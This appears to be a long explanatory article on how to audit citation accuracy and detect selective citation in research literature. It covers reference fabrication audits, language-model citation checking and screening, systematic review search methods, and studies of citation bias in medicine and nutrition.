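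Opening the cited source would catch some of these failures. At least six documents cited a 2014 United Nations report for the 40% figure, but the report does not contain it. However, this check would pass a source that repeats a figure, even if no original data supports it. One article cited 23 sources for the water figure, but none of the 39 citation paths that started from it reached original data.

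Tracing also shows how a claim changes as authors repeat it. In 9% of the paths, an approximate figure or a range became an exact one. For example, one author cited a source that gave irrigation's share of food as 40–45% but wrote 40%. In about 8% of paths, an exact figure became vaguer. Other authors replaced water "withdrawals" with water "consumption", although some of the water that farmers withdraw returns to rivers and aquifers. Raters checking only one step might grade each change as a minor error or let it pass, and would not see how the changes add up over a chain.

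A claim can be true even when the citations for it don't lead to supporting evidence. To test the two figures, Puy and colleagues had to collect estimates from outside the citation network, using hydrological models and agricultural datasets. The estimates of irrigation's share of wheat and maize production ranged from 18% to 50%, and four-fifths of the simulations gave a figure below 40%. For water, the full range was 45% to 90%, but 95% of the simulated values lay between 70% and 85%. The 70% figure may therefore be about right, or a little low, even though most of the authors who repeated it had no good source.

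### References to papers that do not exist

Maxim Topaz's audit in *The Lancet* was far larger than the quotation audits because it checked only whether references existed. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a news report from an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, describes the procedure. Software looked up each reference's identifier and compared the record with the title and other details in the paper. References that did not match went through several filters and then a search of four databases. If none contained the work, the team classed the reference as fabricated.

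They found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000, whereas about one quotation in 12 has a major error. The two rates have different denominators and cover different sets of papers, but the gap is so wide that these differences hardly matter. Nearly all the errors in published medical papers involve real sources. Fabrication can still ruin an individual paper. In one 2025 article on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the team could check were invented, and each listed real urologists as authors.

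The count of 4,046 is probably too low. The team estimated that 91% of the references its system flagged were fabricated but, as Practical Neurology notes, it did not estimate how many the system missed. It also excluded references without a PubMed identifier, which an invented paper may well lack. *MuninAI* (2026) mentions another audit, which covered preprints as well as journal articles and estimated about 146,000 invented citations in 2025 alone.

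Existence checks are becoming routine because software can do them easily. *CiteAudit* (2026), for example, describes a system that tests whether references are real and their details correct. In *MagTrace* (2026), a test of AI systems on questions about magnetic materials, a model working from memory produced 122 citations that led to a readable abstract. All of them would pass an existence check, but in 21 cases the abstract contradicted the claim it was cited to support.

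### Using language models to check quotations

Comparing a claim with its source takes more judgement than looking up a title. Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu, in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, tested several language models on citations that people had already checked, including 220 with errors. The best model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, found only 55 of the errors when it was given the citing paragraph and the whole cited paper. It found 113, or about half, when a second procedure picked out the five most relevant sentences in the cited paper and showed it only those.

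The team then ran the second procedure on 2,898 citations of frequently cited papers, and it flagged 34% of them, twice the rate in the 2025 review. This is not a reliable estimate of how many were wrong, because the procedure misses about half of the known errors and flags some correct citations. The human raters who had labelled the test set did not agree well on whether a citation was accurate (kappa = 0.31), so some of the model's apparent mistakes may be matters of opinion.

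Models do much better on simplified claims than on real citations. Huang and colleagues trained a small model to classify claims by whether the source supports, contradicts or does not address them. They scored it by macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms in one number and weights each category equally, so a model can't score well by calling everything accurate. The model scored 87% on short claims that each made a single point. On 222 real citations from general science journals, no model they tested scored much above 50%, and the best score for the category containing the erroneous citations was below 30%.

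Before training, the model tended to accept any source on the right topic. For example, it accepted the claim that 90% of sudden infant deaths happen before six months of age, although the abstract it was given mentioned neither number. Larger models can make the same mistake. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of legal citations, leading models accepted between 40% and 63% of sources that discussed the right topic but made a different point.

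Checking a citation is difficult partly because the citing sentence often contains more than the source needs to support, such as an example or conclusion the writer has added. In *Understanding before verifying*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore had a model first rewrite each sentence to keep only what the citation was meant to support. They tested this on citations from library and information science that three experts had labelled. Rewriting improved the results for all 18 models, and the best macro F1 was 0.69. It rose to 0.75 when people did the rewriting and chose the relevant passages. The test set had only 144 citations. The researchers chose their main model, GPT-5-mini, partly for its low cost, so a stronger model might do better.

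*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes better results than these on different material, a benchmark of 6,350 miscitations. Models were nearly perfect when they could read the cited paper, but their accuracy fell to between 66% and 80% when it was behind a paywall. Any automated audit will face this problem, because much of the literature is not free to read.

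He and colleagues put the cost of their method at about one cent per citation, so checking a paper with 60 citations would cost less than a dollar. An editor could run it on every submission and have a person check whatever it flags, as He and colleagues recommend. The software may miss some errors, so an unflagged citation is not necessarily correct. Tracing could also be automated. *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning* (2026) proposes having a language model follow a chain of citations and judge each link, much as Puy and colleagues did by hand.

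### How the author's choices limit the result

An audit with a random sample and careful raters can establish how often authors in a set of journals misreport the sources they cite, and whether that rate differs between journals or changes over time. These rates depend on which sources the authors chose to cite, even if the audit traces citations further back. Puy and colleagues found several works from between 1974 and 1990 that had calculated water use by sector and arrived at roughly 70%. No document in the network cited them for the figure, so nobody could have found them by following the network's citations.

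An author can improve the result of an audit by citing less of the evidence. Suppose raters find that five of a review's 50 quotations are wrong, and that all five play down studies that disagree with the author. Either correcting or deleting those five sentences would reduce the error rate from 10% to zero, but if the author deletes them, readers of the review no longer learn that those studies exist.

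## How systematic reviews build an independent list of the evidence

Comparing citation rates requires a list of eligible studies compiled independently of the reference list being checked. Systematic reviewers routinely compile such lists, and the most detailed instructions come from health research. The current edition of Cochrane's handbook, version 6.5 (Cochrane, 2024), has a chapter on searching for and selecting studies, and Cochrane also publishes standards for its reviewers.

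The review of a school reading programme in the earlier example cites 9 of the 20 favourable studies and 1 of the 20 unfavourable ones. Suppose the programme has older pupils read regularly with younger ones. The checker doesn't yet know that there are 40 studies and has to find them.

### Setting the question and the rules

Reviewers usually break a question down into the people, the intervention, the comparison and the outcomes. The checker might ask whether regular reading with an older pupil raises the reading scores of children aged 5 to 11 more than ordinary lessons do. A study is then eligible if it covers this age group, compares pupils in the programme with similar pupils outside it, and tests their reading afterwards.

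Cochrane does not let its reviewers change these eligibility rules because of what the studies found, so they can't disqualify studies whose results they dislike. The rules must also describe what researchers did, because labels such as "double blind" can be ambiguous and leave room for argument later.

Under another standard, Cochrane tells reviewers to include studies with poorly reported results, even though these can't go into the statistical pooling. For example, a study might test pupils' reading but say only that the difference "was not significant", without giving the scores. Excluding such studies could remove disappointing results in particular, because researchers may be more likely to report them this way. Reviewers may exclude a study that never measured the outcome.

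None of this stops someone who already knows the literature from writing convenient rules at the start. Suppose that 12 of the 20 unfavourable studies and 2 of the 20 favourable ones lasted less than 12 weeks. A rule requiring at least 12 weeks sounds reasonable, since reading improves slowly, but it leaves 18 favourable studies and 8 unfavourable ones. If all ten studies that the review cites lasted long enough, the chance that a neutral reviewer would cite at least nine favourable studies out of ten becomes

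[C(18, 9) × C(8, 1) + C(18, 10)] / C(26, 10) = 432,718 / 5,311,735 ≈ 0.08.

Without the rule it was 0.004, so one defensible rule in the protocol has turned strong evidence of a slant into weak evidence. It helps if someone who doesn't know the results writes the rules, but in a small field everyone may know them. The checker can also run the comparison with and without any disputed rule and report both figures. Cochrane suggests a similar analysis when reviewers decide to exclude studies after the protocol is complete.

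### Searching several databases

A single database may miss most of a literature. Cochrane's *Technical Supplement to Chapter 4* (2024) mentions a review of social interventions with 69 relevant studies. Only four of them were in databases such as MEDLINE, the main index of medical journals, while about half were in a specialist transport database. For the reading programme, the checker would search an education database such as ERIC, a psychology database such as APA PsycInfo, and sources of theses and unpublished reports.

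Searching widely makes it harder to favour one side by choosing where to look. Limiting a search to one language can also favour one side, because researchers sometimes choose which language to publish in based on their results. Removing the language filter from an English-language database does not solve this problem, because the database may not cover foreign journals.

The search itself is a string of terms. Synonyms for one concept go together with OR, and AND joins the concepts:

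`("paired reading" OR "peer tutor*" OR "cross-age tutor*") AND (school* OR pupil* OR student*) AND (random* OR control* OR compar*)`

The asterisk stands for any ending, so "tutor*" finds "tutors" and "tutoring". Cochrane advises against using NOT, because it can remove relevant studies. For example, adding NOT "secondary" to exclude secondary schools would also exclude a primary-school study that mentions "secondary outcomes". The choice of search words can also bias the results. If the checker required the word "effective", the search might miss studies whose abstracts report only that the groups did not differ.

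A misspelling or misplaced bracket can make a search miss dozens of studies without producing an error message, so a second searcher should check the search string. The 2015 guideline *PRESS Peer Review of Electronic Search Strategies* lists six things to check: whether the string matches the question, the operators, the database's subject headings, the free-text words, the spelling and syntax, and any limits or filters. Most of the experts surveyed for the guideline thought the best time for this review was after the searcher had prepared the MEDLINE version but before adapting it to other databases.

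Reviewers also record which sources they searched, when, with which terms, and who ran the search. PRISMA, the main reporting guideline for systematic reviews, has an extension for this, PRISMA-S. *PRISMA-LLM* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) describes it as a precedent for giving a technical part of a review its own reporting rules. With a full record, a reader can rerun the search and notice if it leaves out an obvious term. But the record of the final search may leave out earlier attempts. Searchers normally revise their terms after seeing what comes back, and someone who prefers certain results could stop revising when those appear.

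### Screening the records

If the search returns 1,000 records, most will be irrelevant, and the checker can reject them from the title and abstract. Someone has to read the full text of the rest. In a Cochrane review, two people must judge eligibility, and they must agree beforehand on how to settle disagreements. Cochrane prefers that two people screen the titles and abstracts as well, but does not require it.

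A second screener catches mistakes and limits the influence of one person's preferences. If each screener wrongly rejects 10% of the eligible records, one person working alone would lose about four of the 40 studies. If a record stays in whenever either screener keeps it, and their mistakes are independent, the pair would lose only 1%. The real loss will be larger, because a vague abstract may mislead both of them. Two screeners who share a view of the programme may also make the same mistakes in favour of that view.

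Cochrane asks for a count of the records rejected at the first stage and a table of the excluded studies that a reader might have expected to find, with at least one reason for each. A reviewer can still exclude an unwelcome study, but has to report doing so. Screeners also group articles that report the same study, so that a favourable result published three times isn't counted as three favourable studies.

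### Estimating how many studies are missing

A searcher can test a search against studies already known to be eligible, perhaps from an expert or an earlier review. If the search finds 9 of 10, its estimated recall is 90%. This test works only if the searcher didn't use those studies to design the search string. If the searcher adjusts the terms until all ten appear, the result doesn't show how well the search finds other eligible studies.

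Ten known studies are too few to estimate recall precisely. Even if the search finds all ten, its recall could be as low as 74%, by the same calculation as for a sample of citations with no errors. If it finds all of 30 known studies, the lower limit is about 90%. The test may also overestimate recall, because the studies that people already know about tend to be easy to find.

Capture-recapture avoids the need for a known set. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake: they catch some, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks. Two searches can play the same roles. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of eligible studies that each search finds, and m the number that both find. The second search found n₂ studies, and the first search had caught m of these, so the first search's recall is about m/n₂. Dividing n₁ by this recall gives an estimate of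 the total:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose a database search finds 30 eligible studies and a page-by-page search of education journals finds 24, with 18 in common. The estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. Together the searches found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different studies, so about four are missing. With numbers this small, a standard 95% interval for the total extends to about 45, which would mean about nine missing studies.

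The formula assumes that every study is equally easy to find and that finding it in one search makes it no more likely to turn up in the other. These assumptions often fail in a way that matters for cherry-picking. Suppose the 20 favourable studies are prominent and each search has a 90% chance of finding each one, while the 20 unfavourable studies are obscure and each search has a 30% chance. On average, each search finds 18 favourable studies and 6 unfavourable ones, or 24 in all. The expected overlap is 20 × 0.9² + 20 × 0.3² = 18. The formula then gives 24 × 24 / 18 = 32 studies, of which the checker has already found 30.

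The checker would conclude that only two studies were missing, when in fact ten are, nearly all of them unfavourable. A low estimate of missing studies is therefore most reliable when the two searches work differently, for example when one uses keywords and the other involves reading whole journals. Estimating the favourable and unfavourable studies separately would also help, since the formula works correctly within each group in this example. If the searches cover different material, such as journals in different languages, the overlap is small and the estimate can be too high.

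### Why following references is not independent

Looking through the reference lists of studies already in hand is a much easier way to find others, and it can be very productive. *Citation bias in otolaryngology systematic reviews* (Vassar, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier review of complex interventions in which a two-week database search returned 35% of the articles eventually included, while searching references identified 41%.

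Those references reflect other authors' choices about what to cite. Vassar and colleagues mention a comparison of trials of cholesterol-lowering treatment, in which trials that supported the treatment were cited six times as often as those that did not.

Suppose that a database search finds 12 favourable and 12 unfavourable studies of the reading programme but misses 8 of each. If the reference lists of the 24 studies found include 6 of the missing favourable studies and 2 of the missing unfavourable ones, adding these makes the review's list more complete but less balanced, with 18 favourable studies and 14 unfavourable.

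Following citations forwards, to later papers that cite a known study, has a similar weakness, and according to Cochrane's supplement, reviewers should use it only alongside other methods. Cochrane does require reviewers to check the reference lists of the studies they include. Horsley, Dingwall and Sampson (2021), in *Checking reference lists to find additional studies for systematic reviews*, found some evidence from weakly designed studies that this practice helps.

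Vassar and colleagues examined how often systematic reviews in otolaryngology, the study of the ear, nose and throat, search reference lists by hand. Of 539 reviews published between 2008 and 2017, including 37 from Cochrane, 390 (72.4%) had done so. In 228 of those 390 (58.5%), the reviewers ran no other supplementary search, such as a search of trial registers. They still ran their main database search, so the references added to an independent list and did not replace it.

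None of the reviews said which articles came from reference lists, so readers cannot remove them and see whether the conclusions change. Vassar and colleagues suggest that the pooled results may lean towards significant findings, but they did not measure this. They encourage reviewers to move away from searching reference lists. They also recommend labelling the studies found this way and repeating the analysis without them, which seems more useful for a checker. In the reading example, this would recover the original twelve studies on each side and keep the eight extra studies as leads.

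### Studies that nobody published

A journal search cannot find unpublished studies. The antidepressant trials that de Vries and colleagues traced through the US Food and Drug Administration's files show how much these missing studies can matter.

*Can you trust the published literature?*, a chapter of an online textbook on evaluating interventions, follows the same trials through several further stages. Ten trials that the agency had not judged positive were published as positive, because the articles omitted the main outcome or replaced it with another. The table combines this finding with the publication figures.

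| Stage | Positive | Negative or questionable | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trials in the agency's files | 53 | 52 | 50% |
| Published trials, by the agency's verdict | 52 | 25 | 68% |
| Published trials, by the result in the article | 62 | 15 | 81% |

Some of the remaining 15 had abstracts that made the drug look better than the results did. Positive trials are also cited more often, which widens the gap further. If the averages of 92 citations for positive trials and 32 for negative ones apply to the 62 and 15 trials in the last row, about 92% of the citations go to trials that appear positive.

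Independent searching can remove only the last of these distortions. A perfect search of the journals would find 77 of the 105 trials but give readers no sign of the other 28, of which 27 were negative or questionable. The ten altered trials would still appear positive. An author who cited all 77 would represent the published literature fairly but still give a misleading picture of the drugs.

Trials of treatments that need no drug approval also go unpublished. *Does Publication Bias Inflate the Apparent Efficacy of Psychological Treatment* used grants from the US National Institutes of Health as the outside list. It found 55 grants for trials of psychological treatments for depression that had started, and 13 of these led to no publication. The researchers asked the investigators for the missing data. Published comparisons with control groups gave an average effect of 0.52 standard deviations,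 and adding the unpublished ones reduced it to 0.39.

Registers, conference abstracts and regulators' files can add studies that a journal search misses. According to Cochrane's supplement, more than half of the trials reported in conference abstracts are never published in full, and null or negative results take about six to eight years to appear, compared with four or five for positive ones. These sources are also incomplete. Full company reports were available for only 69% of the trials that supported the approval of 30 of the best-selling medicines. The unpublished studies that a reviewer finds may also differ from the ones that remain hidden.

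For the reading programme, the checker could ask funders which evaluations they paid for and then look for the results. If an evaluation was published, an earlier protocol might show whether the researchers changed the main outcome.

### Screening with language models

Screening is much of the work in a systematic review, and language models can now do a large part of it. But the standard measures of their performance can be misleading because nearly all the records are irrelevant. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) reanalysed a test in which one small model rejected every article. The model scored 96% for accuracy but missed all 172 relevant studies.

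Rejecting a relevant article is a worse mistake for the model to make than keeping an irrelevant one. Someone who reads an irrelevant article loses a few minutes before rejecting it, but nobody reads an article the model has rejected, so the mistake goes unnoticed. In a check for cherry-picking, the lost study may be the one the author left out.

Madeyski and colleagues suggest weighting a missed study ten times as heavily as a false alarm, though they say the ratio should depend on the review. The choice of measure can greatly affect how many relevant studies are missed. In one software-engineering review with 9,695 articles, the model with the highest accuracy missed 63.3% of the relevant ones, while the model that did best on a measure with the ten-to-one weighting missed 5.8%.

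Zabaleta and Lin (2026), in *SciLitBench*, tested 22 models with downloadable weights on a review of methods for automating literature reviews. A librarian helped design the search, which returned 42,981 records. The researchers labelled 2,000 of them by hand and looked for a combination of models that missed none of the relevant records in the test portion. The combination they chose used voting, with a low threshold to keep doubtful records in. Only 27.5% of the test records it kept were relevant.

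They then ran it on the other 40,981 records. It kept 4,165, leaving people only about a tenth of the records to read, and they confirmed 1,767 as relevant. To check for relevant records the models had missed, the researchers read a random 500 of the 36,816 rejected records and found two. At that rate, the models missed about 147 relevant records and found about 92% of the relevant records. Because this estimate rests on only two records, the number missed could plausibly be from about 18 to 530, which would mean the models found between 77% and 99%.

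Perfect recall in the test was weaker evidence than it sounds, because the labelled sample contained only 52 relevant records. Finding all of them is consistent with a recall as low as about 94%. Still, for most checkers, reading 90% less is worth losing perhaps 8% of the relevant records, provided that they sample the rejects as Zabaleta and Lin did.

*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) reported a larger loss, using specialists' reviews of dangerous infectious diseases. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b screened abstracts, then the full texts of those it had kept, and found 81% of the studies the specialists had accepted. When it skipped the abstracts and read every full text, it found 89%, but the cost of converting the articles into readable text rose from $37 to $303. When it started from the abstracts the specialists had chosen, it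 found 92%. This suggests that abstracts often don't contain enough information for the model to recognise a relevant study.

The full automated process, including data extraction, took about 20 hours per disease, compared with an estimated 385 hours of human work. But the evaluation covered only articles that the software could download freely and match to the specialists' records, about 27% of the specialists' collection. Performance was similar on a sample of paywalled articles that the researchers had retrieved by hand. A checker without access to those articles would miss far more evidence for that reason than because of the model's mistakes.

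Newer models have since overtaken those in all three studies, so a checker could probably achieve higher recall now than the studies report. The studies also measured screening and did not score models on devising a search, so they don't establish the recall of tools that run their own searches and write cited reports.

How the checker words the instructions also matters. In *SciLitBench*, giving the models explicit reasons to include and exclude records raised a recall-weighted score by 28.8% compared with asking a generic question. The models were much worse at reporting what the studies had found. The best model recovered only 30% of the evaluation results that people had recorded from the full texts, so a checker should be cautious about letting such a model sort studies into favourable and unfavourable.

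Many reviewers use commercial products built on language models, such as Elicit and DistillerSR. In *PRISMA-LLM*, Zabaleta and Lin found that 38% of the papers since 2023 that used software products reported no evaluation of them, compared with 9.3% of the papers that used language models directly. A checker who relies on such a product can first test it on a set of known studies.

### A check that takes an hour

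Few readers will do a systematic review to check one reference list. *Can you trust the published literature?* sets students a shorter exercise: list the background references in a paper, search for relevant articles published at least two years before it, and see whether the ones it left out had positive or negative results. The two-year gap is there because an author can't fairly be blamed for missing a study that had only just appeared. With some of the precautions above, an hour might go like this:

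1. Write down the question, the inclusion rules and the cut-off date before looking at the reference list (5 minutes).
2. Look for a recent systematic review on the question. If there is a good one, use its list of included studies and skip the next step (10 minutes).
3. Run the same search in two databases and keep every eligible study from a fixed number of results, without following references (25 minutes).
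4. Record what each study found, and only then look for it in the reference list (15 minutes).
5. Compare the share of favourable studies that the text cites with the share of unfavourable ones (5 minutes).

A language model can speed up the third step if the reader tells it to keep anything doubtful.

If the reader finds five favourable and five unfavourable studies, and the text cites four of the favourable ones and none of the others, the chance of that result under neutral selection is C(5, 4) / C(10, 4) = 5/210, or about 0.02. If the text cites only three favourable studies and no unfavourable ones, the chance is 0.08. The check can therefore detect an extreme slant but will usually miss a moderate one.

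The reader also loses most of the protection against their own preferences, because nobody else screens the records. A reader who already suspects the author may be quicker to accept studies that the author left out. Search engines that list well-known papers first will hide obscure ones. Capture-recapture is little help with so few studies. If the two databases return seven and six eligible studies, the estimated total is 14 when they have three in common and 21 when they have two.

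Reviewers who read only the abstracts to save time can misclassify a study's findings. The same textbook chapter describes a trial in which 216 children received one of three language programmes or general academic lessons that did not target language. The four groups improved by similar amounts, so the trial gave no evidence that the language programmes worked. But its abstract reported that the children in all four groups had improved significantly, so someone who read only the abstract could easily count the trial as evidence for the programmes.

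## Studies that compare reference lists with the full evidence

Comparing one reference list with the available studies will usually reveal only an extreme slant. Repeating the comparison for dozens of texts can also reveal a moderate one, because chance differences between lists tend to cancel out. Gøtzsche (1987) did this for arthritis drugs in *Reference bias in reports of drug trials*, which he believes was probably the first such study of trials in health care.

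### The arthritis-drug trials

Gøtzsche collected reports of double-blind trials that compared at least two anti-inflammatory drugs in patients with rheumatoid arthritis. He searched Medline, wrote to the manufacturers and checked the reference lists of the reports he found. He found 244 articles, 44 of which described a trial that another article had already reported. Only 12 of the 44 mentioned this, and five other articles cited repeat reports as if they described separate trials.

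He removed the repeats and read the remaining articles in random order. In each one he identified the "new" drug, meaning the one that seemed to interest the authors most, and recorded whether their conclusion favoured it. He looked at the reference lists only after classifying every trial.

For each article, Gøtzsche then calculated the share of cited trials of the new drug that favoured it and compared this with the share among all trials of the drug that the authors could have cited. He assumed that authors could have known about any trial published at least two years earlier. Suppose an article on ketoprofen cites three earlier ketoprofen trials, two of them favourable, and leaves out two unfavourable ones. The favourable share is 2/3 among the cited trials but 2/5 among those available, so he would record a positive selection.

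He could make this comparison for 111 articles. Another 77 cited none of the earlier trials of their drug. In 35 of the 111, the authors could not be selective because all the available trials had the same outcome. Among the other 76, he found 44 positive selections, 22 negative and 10 neutral. If positive and negative selections were equally likely, a split as uneven as 44 to 22 would occur less than 1% of the time.

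The imbalance was greatest when authors had the most trials to choose from. Positive selections outnumbered negative ones by 23 to 7 when at least eight trials were available, by 16 to 11 when there were four to seven, and by 5 to 4 when there were three or fewer.

The result became weaker when Gøtzsche allowed for an innocent explanation, that authors might ignore a trial because it compared the new drug with one not sold in their country. He repeated the analysis using only trials with comparison drugs that the authors had themselves studied or cited. Positive selections still outnumbered negative ones, by 30 to 19, but chance could easily explain that difference. Gøtzsche attributes the weaker result to the narrower comparison, which left authors fewer trials to choose from. This fits the pattern above but doesn't rule out the innocent explanation.

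Gøtzsche's 2021 essay on citation bias contains a small error in its summary of his own research. He writes that he looked for earlier trials of the same two drugs, and then gives the result of 44 to 22. In the original article, that result comes from the wider comparison, which included every trial of the new drug.

The statistical test also has a weakness. An author who chooses trials at random is not always equally likely to make a positive or a negative selection. If three of the four available trials are favourable and the author cites one at random, there is a 75% chance of a positive selection. If six of eight are favourable and the author cites three, the chance is only 36%. Gøtzsche does not report how many of the available trials were favourable, so it is hard to tell whether this weakness made the bias look larger or smaller. Averaging the differences between the favourable shares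 of cited and available trials would avoid the problem, because the average should be about zero under random selection.

### The house-dust-mite reviews

In *Of mites and men*, Schmidt and Gøtzsche (2005) used the same design to study review articles about asthma. Many people with asthma are allergic to house dust mites, and doctors have tried to help them with physical measures such as mattress covers, washing and vacuum cleaning. The study covered 70 narrative reviews, which do not describe a systematic search for evidence, and 63 of them recommended physical measures.

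Thirty-eight of the 63 reviews that recommended physical measures cited at least one randomised trial of them. Compared with the trials available at the time, the selection cited was favourable to the measures in 27 reviews, unfavourable in one and neutral in 10. Another four reviews cited trials but did not recommend physical measures, and the selection was unfavourable in all four. This suggests that reviewers on both sides cited the trials that suited them, although four reviews is a small number.

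Schmidt and Gøtzsche took their list of available trials from a Cochrane review of 28 randomised trials. The Cochrane reviewers had analysed data from 939 patients and found no effect of physical or chemical measures on symptoms, medication use or any other outcome they examined. A later trial of mattress, pillow and quilt covers in 732 patients found no benefit either. Gøtzsche was also an author of the Cochrane review, so he had an interest in showing that its critics had cited selectively.

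### Low coverage and biased coverage

The reviews in the mite study made only 162 of 777 possible trial citations (21%). This figure doesn't show which trials they were more likely to cite.

Robinson and Goodman (2011), in *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research*, measured coverage in a much larger sample. They used 227 meta-analyses that each pooled at least four trials of the same treatment. For each of the 1,523 trials, they calculated the share of earlier trials in the same meta-analysis that its report cited, excluding any from the preceding year. The median share was 21%. The cited trials had enrolled a median of 24% of the earlier participants, so authors were not simply choosing the large trials.

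In 1,101 of the reports, the authors had at least five earlier trials to cite. Of these reports, 254 cited none of the earlier trials and 257 cited only one. The median number cited was two, and it did not rise as more trials became available.

These figures may understate how much authors knew about earlier research. Science News' *Citation amnesia* reports that when Robinson presented the findings at a meeting, some of the audience asked whether authors were citing systematic reviews instead of individual trials. An author who cited only a good review would score zero on this measure. Robinson and Goodman also note that researchers may have considered earlier trials when planning their own without citing them in the final report.

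Low coverage can make individual texts one-sided even when nobody is selective. Suppose there are 20 favourable and 20 unfavourable trials, and every author cites two at random. The chance that both come from the same side is

2 × C(20, 2) / C(40, 2) = 380/780 ≈ 0.49.

Nearly half of the authors would therefore cite only one side. About as many would favor one side as the other, so someone who read many of these reports would get a fair picture, but someone who read only one might not. When citation is biased, the slants do not cancel out, so reading more reports does not help.

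Gøtzsche summarises a 2005 analysis by Fergusson and colleagues of trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during heart surgery. By the twelfth trial, the pooled results showed that the drug greatly reduced the need for blood transfusions, and later trials hardly changed the estimate. Yet trial reports cited a median of only 20% of the earlier trials. Only 7 of the 44 later reports cited the largest trial, which had 1,784 patients, 28 times the median trial size. These figures do not show whether authors preferred to cite trials with a particular result.

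Coverage was even lower in reviews of pneumococcal vaccine, and unfavourable trials received more citations than favourable ones. Hutchison and colleagues (1995), in *Comprehensiveness and bias in reporting clinical trials*, examined 17 reviews published between 1986 and 1988. On average, a review cited 9% of the relevant trials, and nine reviews cited none. Of the other eight, five cited more unfavourable trials than favourable ones, two cited more favourable ones, and one cited equal numbers.

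Eight reviews are weak evidence of a preference, and the age of the trials may explain the pattern. All seven trials in adults published before 1980 supported the vaccine, while six of the seven published later did not. In a field where newer results are more favourable, a preference for recent trials could also look like a bias towards favourable results. Gøtzsche's two-year rule does not solve this problem, because it treats all the older trials as equally likely to be chosen.

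### How citation networks are built

Gøtzsche's method separately compares each reference list with the available trials, although authors often find sources through each other's papers. A citation network can help show this. To build one, a researcher collects the papers that discuss a particular claim, then records each paper's statements about the claim and the other papers it cites to support them.

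For the claim about β amyloid in muscle disease, Greenberg began with 766 potentially relevant papers from PubMed, 242 of which discussed the claim. He identified the papers with original data and sorted the 675 citations by whether they supported the claim. A colleague checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers, including all those with original data.

The finding that 94% of citations went to the four supportive experiments draws on only part of this network. The rest helps to explain how the slant spread. Greenberg counted chains of citations, much as Puy and colleagues later did for irrigation statistics, and found that 95% of them passed through four review articles from one research group. No review article mentioned the critical data, so an author who relied on reviews could easily have missed it.

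Counting paths can exaggerate how widely a claim has spread. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations increased sevenfold, while supportive paths increased 777-fold to 220,553. A single new citation can create many paths because it connects the new paper to every chain that starts from the cited one.

Greenberg also simulated what would have happened if authors who made the claim had acknowledged the contrary evidence available at the time. He ranked the papers using an algorithm similar to those that search engines use to identify authoritative web pages. In the real network, none of the six critical experiments ranked among the ten most authoritative papers. In the simulation, five of the six became authorities. Adding the missing citations mostly accounts for this change, so the simulation illustrates the effect of the omissions but is not independent evidence of bias.

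He then extended the network to nine grant proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded and released to him. They cited the original experiments 23 times. Twenty of these citations went to the supportive papers, one presented critical evidence as critical, and two cited a critical paper as though it supported the claim. The proposals therefore showed the same selective citation as the papers in the network.

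Networks can also reveal copying. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* (Treasure, 2014) describes the reference lists of 51 studies of patients who had surgery to remove bowel cancer that had spread to their lungs. The only study that compared patients with and without the operation cast doubt on its benefit, and it received just two citations. It appeared in 1980, so the earliest of the 51 could not have cited it. Fourteen of the studies cited a 1944 lecture on chest surgery that contained a single case report. Neither the lecture's title nor a normal literature search would have led anyone to the case, so Treasure concludes that authors copied the reference from one another. He was not neutral, because he had publicly challenged the use of this surgery since 2007.

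### Fat-controlled diets and heart disease

*A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* (Leng, 2018) separated authors by their position on whether people who already had heart disease benefited from eating less fat or replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat. By 1968, four randomised trials met Leng's criteria. The researchers who ran the Oslo trial concluded that the diet helped, while those who ran the other three concluded that it did not. No further trial met the criteria before the National Institutes of Health held a conference in 1984 to settle the debate about cholesterol and heart disease, so reviewers had the same four trials to choose from for about 16 years.

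Leng found 62 reviews from this period that cited at least one of the trials and discussed its results. He classified each review by what it concluded from the trial evidence. The reviews cited the Oslo trial 57 times and the three unfavourable trials 64 times in total, an average of about 21 citations for each unfavourable trial. The table shows the number of citations as a share of the number possible.

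| Reviewers' view of the trial evidence | Reviews | Oslo trial | Three unfavourable trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the diet | 28 | 100% | 11% |
| Neutral | 17 | 100% | 57% |
| Does not support the diet | 17 | 71% | 51% |
| All reviews | 62 | 92% | 34% |

Of the 28 supportive reviews, 23 cited only the Oslo trial. Leng counts a review as biased if all the trials it cites are on the same side, which is a strict test for reviews that cite only one. But all 27 reviews that cited a single trial cited Oslo, whereas about seven would have done so if they had chosen at random. Oslo was the only trial with statistically significant results, and reviewers of every opinion may have cited it for that reason.

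The difference between the groups is harder to interpret because Leng classified the reviews by their view of the trials. A reviewer who knew only about the Oslo trial would probably describe the evidence as favourable, which would put the review in the supportive group. Reviewers may therefore have chosen trials to fit their opinions, or formed their opinions from the few trials they knew about. Leng says his analysis cannot distinguish between these explanations. He also warns readers not to use it in the current debate about dietary fat.

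### Research on bisphenol A

Four trials are easy to classify by hand, but larger citation networks can show whether a paper's results still affect how often it is cited after allowing for other influences. Urlings, Duyx and colleagues (2019), in *Selective citation in scientific literature*, studied research on the health effects of bisphenol A, a chemical found in some food containers and can linings. They searched Web of Science and selected 169 papers from 3,412 records. They did not look for more papers in reference lists, to avoid favouring papers that others had cited.

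They then listed all 12,432 cases in which one paper could have cited another that was already available. Authors had made 808 of these potential citations, or 6.5%. Sixty papers received no citations from the others. The network covered many health effects, and an author writing about miscarriage may have little reason to cite a study of diabetes, so the low percentage is not necessarily a sign of neglect.

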